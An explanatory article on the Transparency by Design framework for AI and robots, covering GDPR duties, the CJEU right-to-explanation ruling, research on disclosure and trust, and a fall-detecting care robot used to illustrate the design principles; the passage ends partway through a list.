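# Transparency by design for AI and robots: the work of Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux

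## The three papers and the legal duties they interpret

Transparency by Design is a framework of nine principles for building transparency into an artificial intelligence (AI) system from the start. It is meant to let people learn what the system does with their data and why it reached a decision about them. Four European scholars proposed it in 2020. Heike Felzmann is an ethicist who was then in Galway. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, at Leiden, and Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux, at Zurich and later St. Gallen, work on law and technology. Christoph Lutz, at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo, studies communication and the internet.

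The framework grew out of two papers that the same four scholars published in June 2019. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019), written for roboticists in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, examines what transparency could mean for robots that process personal data and ends with a checklist for developers. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019), in the journal *Big Data & Society*, considers whether telling people everything that European law requires brings the benefits people expect from transparency. It concludes that meeting the legal requirement may not be enough, because the value of a disclosure depends on whether its recipient has grounds to trust whoever makes it. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science and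 Engineering Ethics* in November 2020, considers how an organisation can plan for transparency before it builds a system, and sets out the nine principles.

The *Big Data & Society* paper includes a note that its authors are listed alphabetically and contributed equally, so its claims belong to all four, not to Fosch-Villaronga alone.

The papers deal with cases such as a bank's software refusing a customer's online loan application. This is automated decision-making, in which an automated process reaches a decision about someone with no human involvement. Prospective transparency concerns what the bank told the customer beforehand, including which data it would use, for what purpose, and how its scoring works in general. Retrospective transparency concerns what happens after the refusal. Someone must be able to trace how her data led to this result, see how the system weighed them, and explain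 it to her or to an auditor. A bank can achieve the first without the second if it publishes a careful general description of its model but doesn't know why the model refused this applicant.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on processing personal data, has applied since May 2018. It imposes duties on data controllers, the organisations that decide how personal data are processed, to protect data subjects, the people the data are about.

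The principle in Article 5(1)(a) requires controllers to process data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", but it sets no test for whether they have done so. In the *Big Data & Society* paper, Felzmann and colleagues call it a catch-all that lawyers will typically invoke when no more concrete rule applies.

Article 12 requires information to be concise, intelligible and easy to access, in clear and plain language, especially when it addresses a child. Recitals 39 and 58 repeat this requirement, and Recital 58 also suggests visualisation where appropriate. Recitals are explanatory statements that precede the articles. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they impose no duties by themselves. None of these provisions settles who must be able to understand the information. The paper on robots discusses at length elderly people with dementia and children with autism, for whom a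 notice that satisfies a lawyer may be useless. A speaker such as Alexa also has no screen on which to display a notice.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to tell people who it is, which data it processes, for how long and why. Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data directly from the person, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets people ask for such information. All three articles contain the same clause on automated decisions. It requires the controller to state the significance and expected consequences for the person and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", though the GDPR does not define "meaningful".

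Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example, from Recital 71, is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state her view and contest the outcome.

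Much of this was open to argument in 2019, including how much human attention a decision needs before it is no longer "solely" automated. EU data protection authorities had said in 2017 that a token review is not enough, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 bans such decisions by default or only gives people a right to object. The authorities read it as a ban, which would mean the bank needs an exception before it switches the software on. If it were only a right to object, the bank could use the software until a customer objected.

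### The case for informing people

These duties rest on what the four authors treat as the informational view, that transparency consists in disclosing information, which people then use to decide for themselves. The case for this view is strong, though they go on to criticise it. The bank knows how its model works and what information it holds on the applicant, but she doesn't, so she cannot compare lenders sensibly, spot an error in her file or argue with the refusal. Disclosure gives her some of that knowledge and leaves the choice with her. Public disclosure also gives everyone the information without their having to bargain for it, and people need to see an organisation's process before they can hold it to account.

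The ethical basis is autonomy, the idea that people should make their own decisions by weighing information against their convictions and values. Medical ethics turned this idea into a practical standard, informed consent. In the robot article, Felzmann and colleagues use the version by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook is a standard work in the field. Under their version, a person must have the capacity to consent and must not be coerced. She must receive the information relevant to her decision, including risks, costs and benefits, in a form she can understand, and have a real opportunity to understand it. She must then actively authorise what follows.

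Ticking a box under a privacy policy meets the last condition and nominally meets the one about disclosure, but it does badly on the rest. Users often have little choice but to accept. The text is long on details they don't care about and vague about what matters to them. Nothing in the process checks whether they understood it, whereas a surgeon can at least notice that a patient looks confused. The authors grant that the full standard is demanding even with a trained professional in the room, so a web form is unlikely to meet it.

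This is a good argument against tick-boxes, but it applies to less of the GDPR than it may seem. The duties in Articles 13 to 15 apply whether or not the controller relies on consent, and a bank may well rely on the contract exception instead. A defender of the informational view could also accept every criticism and ask for better notices. The authors think better notices would still fall short because they hold a relational view, which treats disclosure as communication between a provider and a user.

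### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2019, people disagreed about whether the refused applicant could learn why the bank had refused her in particular, though nobody doubted that she could learn something.

Sceptics of a right to explanation under the GDPR had two textual arguments. First, the word "explanation" appears in Recital 71 but not among the safeguards listed in Article 22, and a recital cannot add a duty that the articles leave out. Second, Article 13 requires the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it collects the data, before any decision exists, so the same words in Article 15 could hardly mean the reasons for a particular decision. On this reading, a person scored by an automated system was entitled only to a general account of the scoring. Other scholars, including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, replied that information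 is meaningful only if it lets people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

Felzmann and colleagues leaned towards the second camp because they found the wording of Article 15 very close to the idea of an explanation. They called the level of detail unclear. They thought that a meticulous technical account would defeat the purpose, and that the explanation should be judged by what the person asking can use. In their view, she should learn the main factors in the decision, or how a change in some factor would alter it.

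They also saw any such right as limited, because an explanation tells the applicant how the bank reached its decision without showing that the decision was justified. They therefore took up Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's proposal for a "right to reasonable inferences". It would require a controller to show in advance why it needs certain data to draw a conclusion about someone, and that its methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

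### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, considered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, judgment of 27 February 2025). A mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency argued that the logic was a trade secret and lost in October 2019, four months after the *Big Data & Society* paper came out. It had told CK little more than that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit.

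CK then tried to enforce the decision in her favour, and a Vienna court had to decide what the agency had to tell her. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

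The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Its main reason was that people cannot contest a decision, as Article 22 entitles them to, if they do not understand what led to it. The court used Recital 71 as evidence of Article 15's purpose, so the argument that a recital cannot count fails. It also required the controller to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so a general account of the scoring is not enough.

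The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the system, the controller must still enable the person to understand which of her data went into the decision. The Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is very nearly the test the four authors had favoured in 2019. The agency also had to explain why its "actual" profiling differed from the favourable score it had sent.

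A controller can no longer withhold an explanation just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. An Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR.

So the existence of the right is settled, and the level of detail it requires is perhaps half settled. If a lender tells a refused applicant that the software would have approved her with €300 more in monthly income, or with two more years at the same address, she can contest the decision or try again later. But she still does not know why time at an address should count, and the judgment gives her no way to make the lender justify counting it, a gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt pointed to in 2019.

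Two further limits of the ruling matter for the papers. First, it covers only decisions within Article 22, so it does not apply to a care robot that only adapts its behaviour to its user, or to a score that a human genuinely weighs before deciding. Second, judging by what the expert asked for, the agency's score seems to have come from a formula with a value for each factor. The CJEU therefore did not have to consider how to explain the output of a deep neural network faithfully, the case that worried the authors most.

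Companies that only produce scores cannot easily avoid the ruling. The CJEU had paused CK's case until it decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Rijo's summary, it held in that case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), has since read the 2025 judgment strictly. It warned the financial services trade body in a letter that a blanket description of the scoring would probably not suffice, that the answer must address the individual case, and that breaches can bring fines.

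### Whether the Digital Omnibus has changed these articles

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the main part of the Digital Omnibus package, would amend the GDPR but has not yet been adopted. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. On 17 November, in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, Turki (2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned. A companion proposal, easily confused with this one, received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), but it amends the EU's AI Act, not the GDPR.

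If passed, the GDPR proposal would add an exception to the duty to inform, let controllers resist access requests they consider abusive, and make clear that Article 22 can permit an automated decision even where a human could have taken it. The EU's data protection board and supervisor, EDPB and EDPS (2026), support lighter information duties but object to treating a request as abusive on the grounds that the person has a purpose other than data protection. This matters for people like the loan applicant, who may want her file mainly to fight the refusal. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, the two bodies also want to keep Article 22's prohibition in principle, which the CJEU has confirmed.

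## Why giving people information may not earn their trust

*Transparency you can trust* contrasts the informational view of transparency with a performative view to show why meeting the GDPR's requirements may not be enough. The performative view treats disclosure as a social act in which people choose what to reveal and how to present it, and can conceal things by doing so. With their relational view, Felzmann and colleagues try to keep what is right in both.

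### Disclosure as a performance

In a 2019 review, Albu and Flyverbom sorted research on transparency in organisations into two approaches. One treats transparency as the release of information that others can check, as when a shopping mall announces at the entrance that it tracks shoppers with facial recognition. In the other, the performative view, researchers look at who chose the material, who edited it and what they hoped to achieve. Their example is Edward Snowden's disclosures about secret US surveillance. The public focused on the contents, but professionals had curated the documents and released them with strategic aims. A reader who considers only the contents will miss this, even if the documents are accurate.

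Felzmann and her colleagues apply this to Google's 2019 privacy policy. They found that it described the types of data Google collected in detail, and in parts in a very user-friendly way. But it explained what Google did with the data only through general statements about improving the user experience, which they call practically meaningless. They suspect that Google meant the detail to hide the vagueness. The text alone can't establish that, since lawyers also draft purposes broadly to keep a client's options open, but either way readers didn't learn what Google did with their data.

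Too much information can have the same effect. Ananny and Crawford, two critics of the transparency ideal, pointed out in 2018 that a company can release more than any layperson could sift through. For example, Google and Facebook let users download their personal data, but the files can be too large and badly formatted to read. According to Felzmann and colleagues, the GDPR seems to forbid this but leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

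Their last complaint is that users may understand a notice and still be unable to act on it. Google, Apple and Amazon sell interconnected services, so refusing one may impair the others, and switching to another provider is expensive. The problem is market power, and even a perfectly honest notice wouldn't solve it. Rules that made rival devices work together would probably help more than better wording.

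### Trust and trustworthiness

Felzmann and her colleagues base the relational view on the work of the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that giving someone information is valuable partly because the act itself can reassure her that nobody is deceiving or coercing her. A bank that explains its scoring before anyone asks shows that it is willing to answer for that scoring. If it stays silent after a customer has asked, she may reasonably suspect that it doesn't care whether she can trust it.

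Trust is a person's willingness to rely on another, and trustworthiness is whether the other deserves it. Customers can trust a lender that exploits them, or distrust one that treats them well. Felzmann and her colleagues draw four main marks of trustworthiness from the philosophical literature: telling the truth, not exploiting the other person's vulnerability, contributing to the benefits that person expects, and being willing to be held to account. They also follow the philosopher Nancy Potter in treating trustworthiness as a stable disposition, which people have to judge from conduct over time, so a single clear notice is weak evidence of it. They cite Shoshana Zuboff's history of the big technology companies, in which a long record of broken commitments and hidden exploitation outweighs the official statements of goodwill.

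So the applicant should want to know how the bank has treated other people it refused, and whether its earlier statements turned out to be true. But that history is almost as hard for her to investigate as the bank's model.

### What the user studies had found by 2019

The paper includes a table of eleven studies, published between 2000 and 2018, on how transparency affects users. Felzmann and colleagues call the results mixed and see no clear case, from the user's point of view, for making intelligent systems more transparent.

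The table supports a slightly more favourable conclusion. Only six of the eleven studies measured trust. Three of these reported that explanations increased it, for an activity-recognition system, music recommendations and a mobile app. One, on an art recommender, found no effect on trust, although people accepted more of the recommendations. The other two found that the effect depended on how much the system disclosed. The remaining five studies measured other outcomes, such as satisfaction, blame or awareness, which is partly why the results look mixed.

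*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), one of the two studies on the amount of disclosure, reports a field experiment in an online course where students marked each other's work and an algorithm produced the grade. According to WARC, a marketing research service, the sample was 103 students on Coursera. Each saw one of three levels of detail. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they also saw an explanation of the grading procedure. Giving them further information about the outcome reduced their trust again. Kizilcec found that the level of detail made no difference to trust among students who got the grade they expected.

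With 103 students spread over three conditions, the disappointed groups must have been small, so the right amount of detail is uncertain. But like those students, the refused loan applicant has had bad news from an algorithm, and an explanation of the procedure may do more for her than a printout of her data. A 2018 study of online advertising, led by Motahhare Eslami, also supported a moderate amount of detail, since explanations that were too vague or too specific made people uneasy. In the music study, however, users did best with complete explanations.

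Two more of the studies concern Facebook's news feed. For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues built a tool that let users compare their feed with an unfiltered version. Of the participants, 63% had not known that an algorithm chose what they saw, and many had assumed that missing posts meant friends were excluding them. Some were angry at first, especially when the algorithm had hidden close friends and family. Two to six months later, most were about as satisfied as they had been before learning of the algorithm, but they used Facebook more actively and felt more in control. Perhaps they did have more control, if they had started using settings they used to ignore, but Facebook would have reason to welcome the feeling either way.

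In a 2018 experiment, Rader, Cotter and Cho tested four kinds of explanation of the same feed: what the algorithm does, how it does it, why, and with what objective. Felzmann and colleagues report that the explanations made people more aware of the algorithm and had some effect on accountability, but little on whether people could interpret its output or thought it correct. Explanations of what and how worked better than those of why and of the objective. This finding fits slightly awkwardly with the complaint about Google, whose policy was detailed on the what and vague on the why. Still, a statement of purpose may matter a great deal to users' interests even if it does little to change their perceptions.

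Most of the eleven studies took place in the United States, and the authors warn that the results may not transfer to Europe. A bigger problem for their argument is that none of the studies, as the table describes them, compares a provider that deserves trust with one that doesn't. The relational view requires that comparison, because a disclosure that raises trust in both equally doesn't help people tell them apart.

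### The case against transparent robots

Felzmann and colleagues found similarly uneven results for robots. In one experiment, Kim and Hinds found that transparency had little effect on how people divided credit and blame between the robot and themselves. Kwon and colleagues found that a warning about a robot did not change how competent people thought it was, at least in the short run. Wang and colleagues found that people thought a robot teammate was more open and competent when its explanations gave numbers for its uncertainty, and more predictable when they described its sensor readings in words.

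The article also cites work by Petisca, Dias and Paiva as a case where transparency made people think worse of a robot. The work seems to be weak support for that claim, since the title of their paper is about a robot's social and emotional behaviour. Much of the other evidence comes from a single 2018 workshop, where some contributors had no results yet.

At that workshop Kerstin Fischer argued that transparency is undesirable in human-robot interaction, for three reasons:

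- It can destroy the illusion that robots resemble humans, which helps people interact with them smoothly.
- If people learn that a robot has a high-level ability, they assume it also has the lower-level abilities that a human would need for it. Someone who hears that a robot can hold a conversation might assume that it can hear her from the next room.
- If people learn about a low-level ability, they draw unwarranted conclusions about what else the robot can do.

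The last two are good reasons to disclose more, by saying both what a robot can do and what it can't. The first is harder to answer, because a care robot may well work better when its user half forgets that it is a machine. But the same article observes that people who relate to robots as living beings may not expect them to collect data. Someone who benefits from the illusion may therefore be giving up information without realising it, which is hard to reconcile with truthfulness as a mark of trustworthiness.

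Huang and colleagues made the more limited proposal that users need to know only what a robot would do in critical states, where its choice of action matters a lot. They argued that seeing its behavior in those states would help people decide when to trust it. This is closer than most of the work to the comparison that the relational view requires, because the aim is for people to trust the robot only where that trust is warranted. One weakness is that somebody has to decide which states are critical. A definition based on the robot's actions would also miss most privacy problems, since a robot can record just as much when its choice of action matters little.

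### The evidence since 2025

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, mostly of non-generative AI. They found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This is weak on the scale they use in the paper, though they call it moderate in the abstract, and it implies that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain (I² = 78%), so the average is a poor guide to any one system. A third of the studies used qualitative methods such as interviews, and it isn't obvious how to get a correlation from those.

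One project that Atf and Lewis describe fits the relational view better than the average does. In Vienna, Cech and Wagner worked with residents of a new district on a tool that displayed each person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated the explanations of how the tool calculated the footprint, but these had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it rather than a profit-seeking company.

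*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that, across thirteen experiments, people and firms lost trust when they disclosed using AI in their work. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell by 16% among students whose professor used AI for grading, 18% among investors who saw a firm disclose AI use in its ads, and 20% among clients of graphic designers. Gentler wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the fall. Trust also fell among people who liked technology, but by less.

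In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse whose managing director had sent a colleague a notice of termination. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. The average trust score was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.03). The effect is fairly large and the sample is small, but a replication showed the same pattern. Schilke and Reimann think people first find the use of AI atypical, then doubt the person's commitment and authenticity. If so, disclosure should reduce trust less as AI use becomes routine.

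In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found what they call an "AI penalty", both for messages that AI had written and for messages it had only helped with. Trusting News, in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, reported that learning of AI use affected readers more than detailed explanations reassured them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) is less discouraging. In its experiment, 40 people read news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Not every disclosure reduced trust, and about two-thirds of the readers said they preferred the detailed kind.

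These results bear only indirectly on a bank's duty to explain a refusal. The applicant already knows that software refused her, whereas someone who admits to using ChatGPT may be volunteering something the audience will hold against them. But Schilke and Reimann found the penalty even when the audience already knew that AI was involved, which weakens this distinction. A fall in trust can also be the right outcome. If a professor's AI grades badly, students should trust the grades less once they know about it.

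### Whether an untrustworthy firm can send the same signal

Disclosure may matter because it signals that a firm is willing to answer to others, but an unwilling firm can send the same signal. A signal separates honest firms from dishonest ones only if it is harder for the dishonest ones to send, and a polished privacy notice is about as easy for either to produce. Dishonest firms may even gain more from it. Felzmann and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that an offer of transparency can itself make users more loyal, so that they stay with an open system even when a less open one is more accurate and would serve them better.

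*Transparency you can trust* already replies that outside accountability has to back the signal. It puts most weight on democratic and legal accountability, because users have so little power over the companies. An effective regulator makes a false or evasive notice expensive for the firm that issues it. Without one, users have to work out on their own which companies deserve trust, and companies can manipulate them more easily.

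In experiments on AI disclosure, Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's AI use than when the person admitted it. Admitting it therefore preserves more trust if exposure is certain. But if admission reduces trust by D and exposure reduces it by a larger amount E, someone who cares only about keeping trust does better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below D/E. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as admission, for example, silence is the better choice until the chance of exposure reaches one half.

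The chance of exposure may be low unless somebody checks. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long et al., 2025), a study of public health messages, found that audiences did not suspect AI in undisclosed messages of professional quality, but that trust in the source fell substantially if AI use was revealed later. Schilke and Reimann recommend that any disclosure mandate come with robust enforcement, since otherwise only the people who comply lose trust.

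The authors' reply is plausible, but it somewhat weakens the relational view. If the applicant believes the bank's notice because of enforcement, the applicant is mostly trusting the regulator, and the bank's show of openness adds less than the authors suggest. The authors also cite no evidence that people judge notices more accurately where enforcement is stronger.

Disclosure has some value even without enforcement, because it commits a firm to a statement that somebody else can check later. The Austrian credit agency sent CK a favourable score, which didn't help her by itself but became evidence in court that something was wrong.

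### Content moderation as virtue, relation and system

The 2020 paper is more specific about outside accountability. Felzmann and colleagues adopt three perspectives on transparency from Albert Meijer, a public administration scholar. As a virtue, transparency is an organisation's consistent openness about what it does, whoever the audience is. As a relation, it holds between an organisation and a particular recipient, so it depends on what that recipient understands. As a system, it includes the laws, regulators and internal rules that determine whether disclosure has any consequences.

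They illustrate this with social media companies such as Facebook and Twitter, which used both software and human moderators to remove posts. Under public pressure, some platforms had begun to publish reports of aggregate figures, but individual users often still could not find out why a post had been removed or how to pursue the matter. The platforms therefore did not meet even the informational view's standard of transparency.

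The reports are weak evidence that the companies have the virtue of transparency. The companies talked about moral responsibility when they released them, but the authors doubt that their wider conduct matched this talk.

The relational failure was that dissatisfied users had nowhere to take their complaints and little reason to think they could influence the company. Felzmann and colleagues draw on research by Nicolas Suzor and colleagues, who wanted platforms to tell users exactly which post or passage had caused the problem. They also wanted platforms to explain who writes the rules, how moderators learn them, how consistent the decisions are and what happens after a mistake.

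A user who received all this would still know only about her own case, not whether the platform removed one group's posts more often than another's. Suzor and colleagues therefore asked for large-scale access to data on individual decisions, along with close study of the platforms' internal processes. The system perspective also includes the moderators. A removal notice would not tell the user that platforms outsourced much of this work to countries such as the Philippines, India and Mexico, often under poor conditions and with material that could traumatise the people reviewing it.

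Felzmann and her colleagues consider all three perspectives essential, which doesn't help a platform decide whether to pay first for better individual explanations or for data access. Data access also wouldn't be enough by itself. They use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an organisation must justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgment, and may face consequences. They point out that anyone can read the edit history of a Wikipedia article, but the person or bot that inserted an error may never have to justify it. Moderation data would have the same limitation unless a regulator had the staff to analyse them and the power to act on what it found.

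## How to design for transparency: the robot checklist and the nine principles

Developers who take the relational view still have to decide what to tell whom, and when. Felzmann and colleagues offer two procedures for deciding this. The robot checklist has five tasks, mostly about communicating with users. The nine principles also cover how an organisation documents a system and answers for it afterwards.

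Suppose a care home uses a robot that watches for falls and alerts staff. Over three months it raises 120 alerts, of which 90 are real falls and 30 are false alarms, and it misses another 10 falls. So 75% of the alerts are correct (90 of 120), and the robot detects 90% of the falls (90 of 100). A manufacturer could truthfully advertise either figure alone, but staff need the first to judge how far to trust an alert and the second to judge how far they can rely on the robot to alert them when someone falls.

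Real systems can do much worse. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) tested a ceiling-mounted camera system at a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and similar disorders. Researchers who reviewed the video found 74 falls. The system had detected 39 of them (52.7%), and only 45.3% of its alerts were correct. But staff had reported 21 of the falls (28.4%). Six residents accounted for all 74, so rates elsewhere could be quite different.

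The staff figure matters because the home knows about the 10 falls the robot missed only if somebody looks for them. If staff noticed three of the 10, the home would count 93 falls and report that the robot detects 97% of falls.

### Why robots are hard to make transparent

Engineers and lawyers use the word "transparent" differently. In computing, a transparent process runs without the user noticing it, whereas the GDPR requires controllers to make their processing noticeable.

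A care robot also involves many parties. In the robot article, Felzmann and colleagues list the managers who decide to use it, the staff who work with it, the relatives who make decisions about a resident's involvement, the resident, the developer and the infrastructure providers. The resident sees only the robot and may not know that a company elsewhere processes what it records.

Many residents can't use an ordinary notice. About half of nursing home residents have moderate to severe cognitive impairment, according to *Robots in Nursing Homes*. Residents who treat the robot as a living being may not think to ask what it records.

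To sort out who needs what, the four authors adapted a list by a machine-learning researcher, Adrian Weller. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, distinguished eight purposes of transparency. Grouped by stakeholder, the adapted version comes to this:

| Stakeholder | What transparency is for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Checking that the system works, fixing errors and improving it |
| User | Getting a general sense of what the system does and why; learning the reason for a particular decision, checking it and challenging it |
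| Society | Understanding the system's strengths and limits, and overcoming a reasonable fear of the unknown |
| Expert or regulator | Auditing a decision in detail, especially after harm |
| Deployer | Keeping users comfortable enough to continue, or leading them to act, for example to buy something |

The deployer's purposes are the suspicious ones. Weller distinguishes an explanation's audience from its beneficiary, and here the user is the audience but the deployer benefits. He cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason and 94% when they gave a real one. Saying they had to make copies, which explains nothing, worked 93% of the time. A recorded message that the robot has a camera "because it needs to see" might reassure a resident in the same way.

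The adapted table omits this warning. It also omits one of Weller's eight purposes, monitoring and testing for safety standards, which may matter most for a fall detector.

### The five tasks of the checklist

**Mapping the data flow.** Developers record who collects personal data and how, where the data go, who processes them and with what safeguards, where and for how long they are stored, and when they are erased. They should consult GDPR experts about which duties follow. The fall robot's map has to include bedrooms, since *Robots in Nursing Homes* reports that 66% to 75% of falls happen in the resident's own room. The map is shorter if the robot analyses images inside the camera, as Kamo and colleagues' system did.

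**Separate the stakeholders' needs.** Developers identify where people will use the robot, the main user groups, what each group already knows and wants to know, and which impairments affect how it can receive information. Design use cases help identify the settings, and experts who know those settings help answer the other questions. Developers should also ask each group's representatives about its knowledge, interests and impairments. In our care home, the night nurse may care most about false alarms, and a resident's daughter may care most about who can see her father undressing.

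**Adapt the communication.** Each group should get its own version, in a suitable medium and somewhere easy to find. This takes expertise in human-robot interaction, along with the same context experts and representatives. A resident with poor sight might need a spoken explanation, repeated on different days. In substance, the home could tell people the following:

| Recipient | What to tell them |
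|---|---|
| Resident | What the robot records, who sees it and how to object. It misses about one fall in ten, so call for help if you can. |
| Nurse | One alert in four is false, but go every time. Silence doesn't prove that nobody has fallen, so keep doing the usual rounds. |
| Manager | Both rates, how someone counted the missed falls, when and where errors cluster, and how much staff time the 30 false alarms took. |
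| Auditor | Everything the manager gets, plus a record of each alert and the response to it, the software version and settings, and enough raw data to recount the falls. |

Developers **test the design with users**. They track whether people use the transparency functions, watch how they react, check what they understood, ask whether they are satisfied, and revise the design. This requires specialists in human-robot interaction as well as users. The photocopier experiment suggests that understanding and satisfaction need separate tests. To test understanding, developers could ask the nurse whether she can skip a round when the robot has been quiet all night.

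**Guide users.** People need to know that the explanations exist, how to get them and what choices they have about receiving them. This step draws on Articles 12 to 15 and 22 of the GDPR, the requirements of informed consent, and again expertise in human-robot interaction. The home might show each resident and family how to replay the explanation or ask for a person. Although guidance comes last in the checklist, it would be sensible to test it too.

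The checklist gives practical guidance on communication, but a developer could complete all five tasks without measuring how many falls the robot misses. The nine principles do more to address this.

### What the framework borrows

The framework is modelled on Privacy by Design, which Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s and later published as seven principles while she was Ontario's privacy commissioner. In *Privacy by Design* (2009), she wanted organisations to prevent invasions of privacy rather than remedy them, to build protection into a system's architecture, and to look for designs that serve privacy and other goals together.

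Felzmann and colleagues draw three lessons from privacy by design. Broad principles can become law, as Cavoukian's did in Article 25 of the GDPR. Design decisions shape how people later use a technology and how it affects them. And designers who consider a value from the start can balance it with others, rather than having to add it later as a constraint.

The analogy with privacy by design is weaker in one respect, because even a well-designed transparent system depends on somebody to read, ask or inspect. Under Cavoukian's second principle, privacy is the default, so a person keeps it without doing anything.

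The other source is *Transparent Predictions* (2013), by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, on how governments use data to predict unlawful behaviour. Zarsky divides this process into three stages: collecting and combining the data, analysing them, and using the results. The framework adapts these stages into three phases, design, information and management, which follow the organisation's work more than the data. Zarsky's stages reappear in the fourth principle.

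### Design: principles 1 to 3

Principle 1 is to be proactive. Before building anything, designers and managers decide how to make the system's decision-making standards accessible and comprehensible. They may have to choose between a more accurate model and one whose decisions people can trace, and Felzmann et al. accept that an untraceable system may be unjustifiable in some contexts. If the developers of our robot put this off, the software may end up logging only its alerts. A missed fall would then leave no record, and nobody could find out why the robot missed it.

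Principle 2 is to treat transparency as an integrative process. Developers document the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the decisions, and show how each part contributes to meeting the system's standards. They also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Min and Min (2026), who also use a fall detector as their example in *AI in Long-Term Care*, argue that even an accurate one is unreliable if staff don't verify alerts, respond in time and learn from failures. On that view, the documentation should cover the nurse's pager and the staffing rota as well as the model. If a resident lay on the floor for an hour, the home would need those records to establish whether the camera, the software, the pager or the rota was at fault.

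Principle 3 is to address each audience. The public mostly needs to know how the system works in general, an affected person needs to know about her own case, and regulators can handle technical material. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study with people who build systems out of several language models, one participant thought users gained more from summaries of purpose and outcomes than from technical details. Participants in compliance-heavy work wanted transparency for auditing. This difference fits the principle, though a few interviews are thin evidence.

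Every additional version costs money and can become outdated, so the organisation must decide which groups get their own. The versions must not contradict each other, as they would if families read in their brochure that the robot "detects falls" while nurses read in their manual that it misses some.

### Information: principles 4 to 6

Principle 4 is to explain which data the system uses and how, including which stages outsiders can inspect and where humans intervene. People care most about Zarsky's last stage, when the nurse gets an alert, but the earlier stages determine the system's biases. Kamo and colleagues note that many fall-detection systems rely on simulated falls or lack validation on real patients like theirs. If our robot learned from falls staged by actors, it may not recognise a resident sliding slowly out of a wheelchair.

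The developer has to choose how much to disclose about the early stages, because releasing all the raw data would cost a lot, reveal private information about the people in it and help few readers. But the developer has disclosed too little if nobody at the home can say whose falls the software learned from.

Principle 5 is to explain the decision criteria and justify them. Criteria contain value judgments, even for a simple fall alarm. Suppose a more sensitive setting would detect 96 of the 100 falls but raise 200 alerts, 104 of them false. The home would catch six more falls but get 74 more false alarms, about twelve for each extra fall. Someone has to decide whether that is worth it, because technical facts alone can't determine the answer, and the principle requires them to give reasons that others can examine.

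For the reasons, the authors turn again to Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), whose test has three questions:

1. Why are these data an acceptable basis for drawing inferences?
2. Why are the inferences acceptable and relevant for this purpose or this type of decision?
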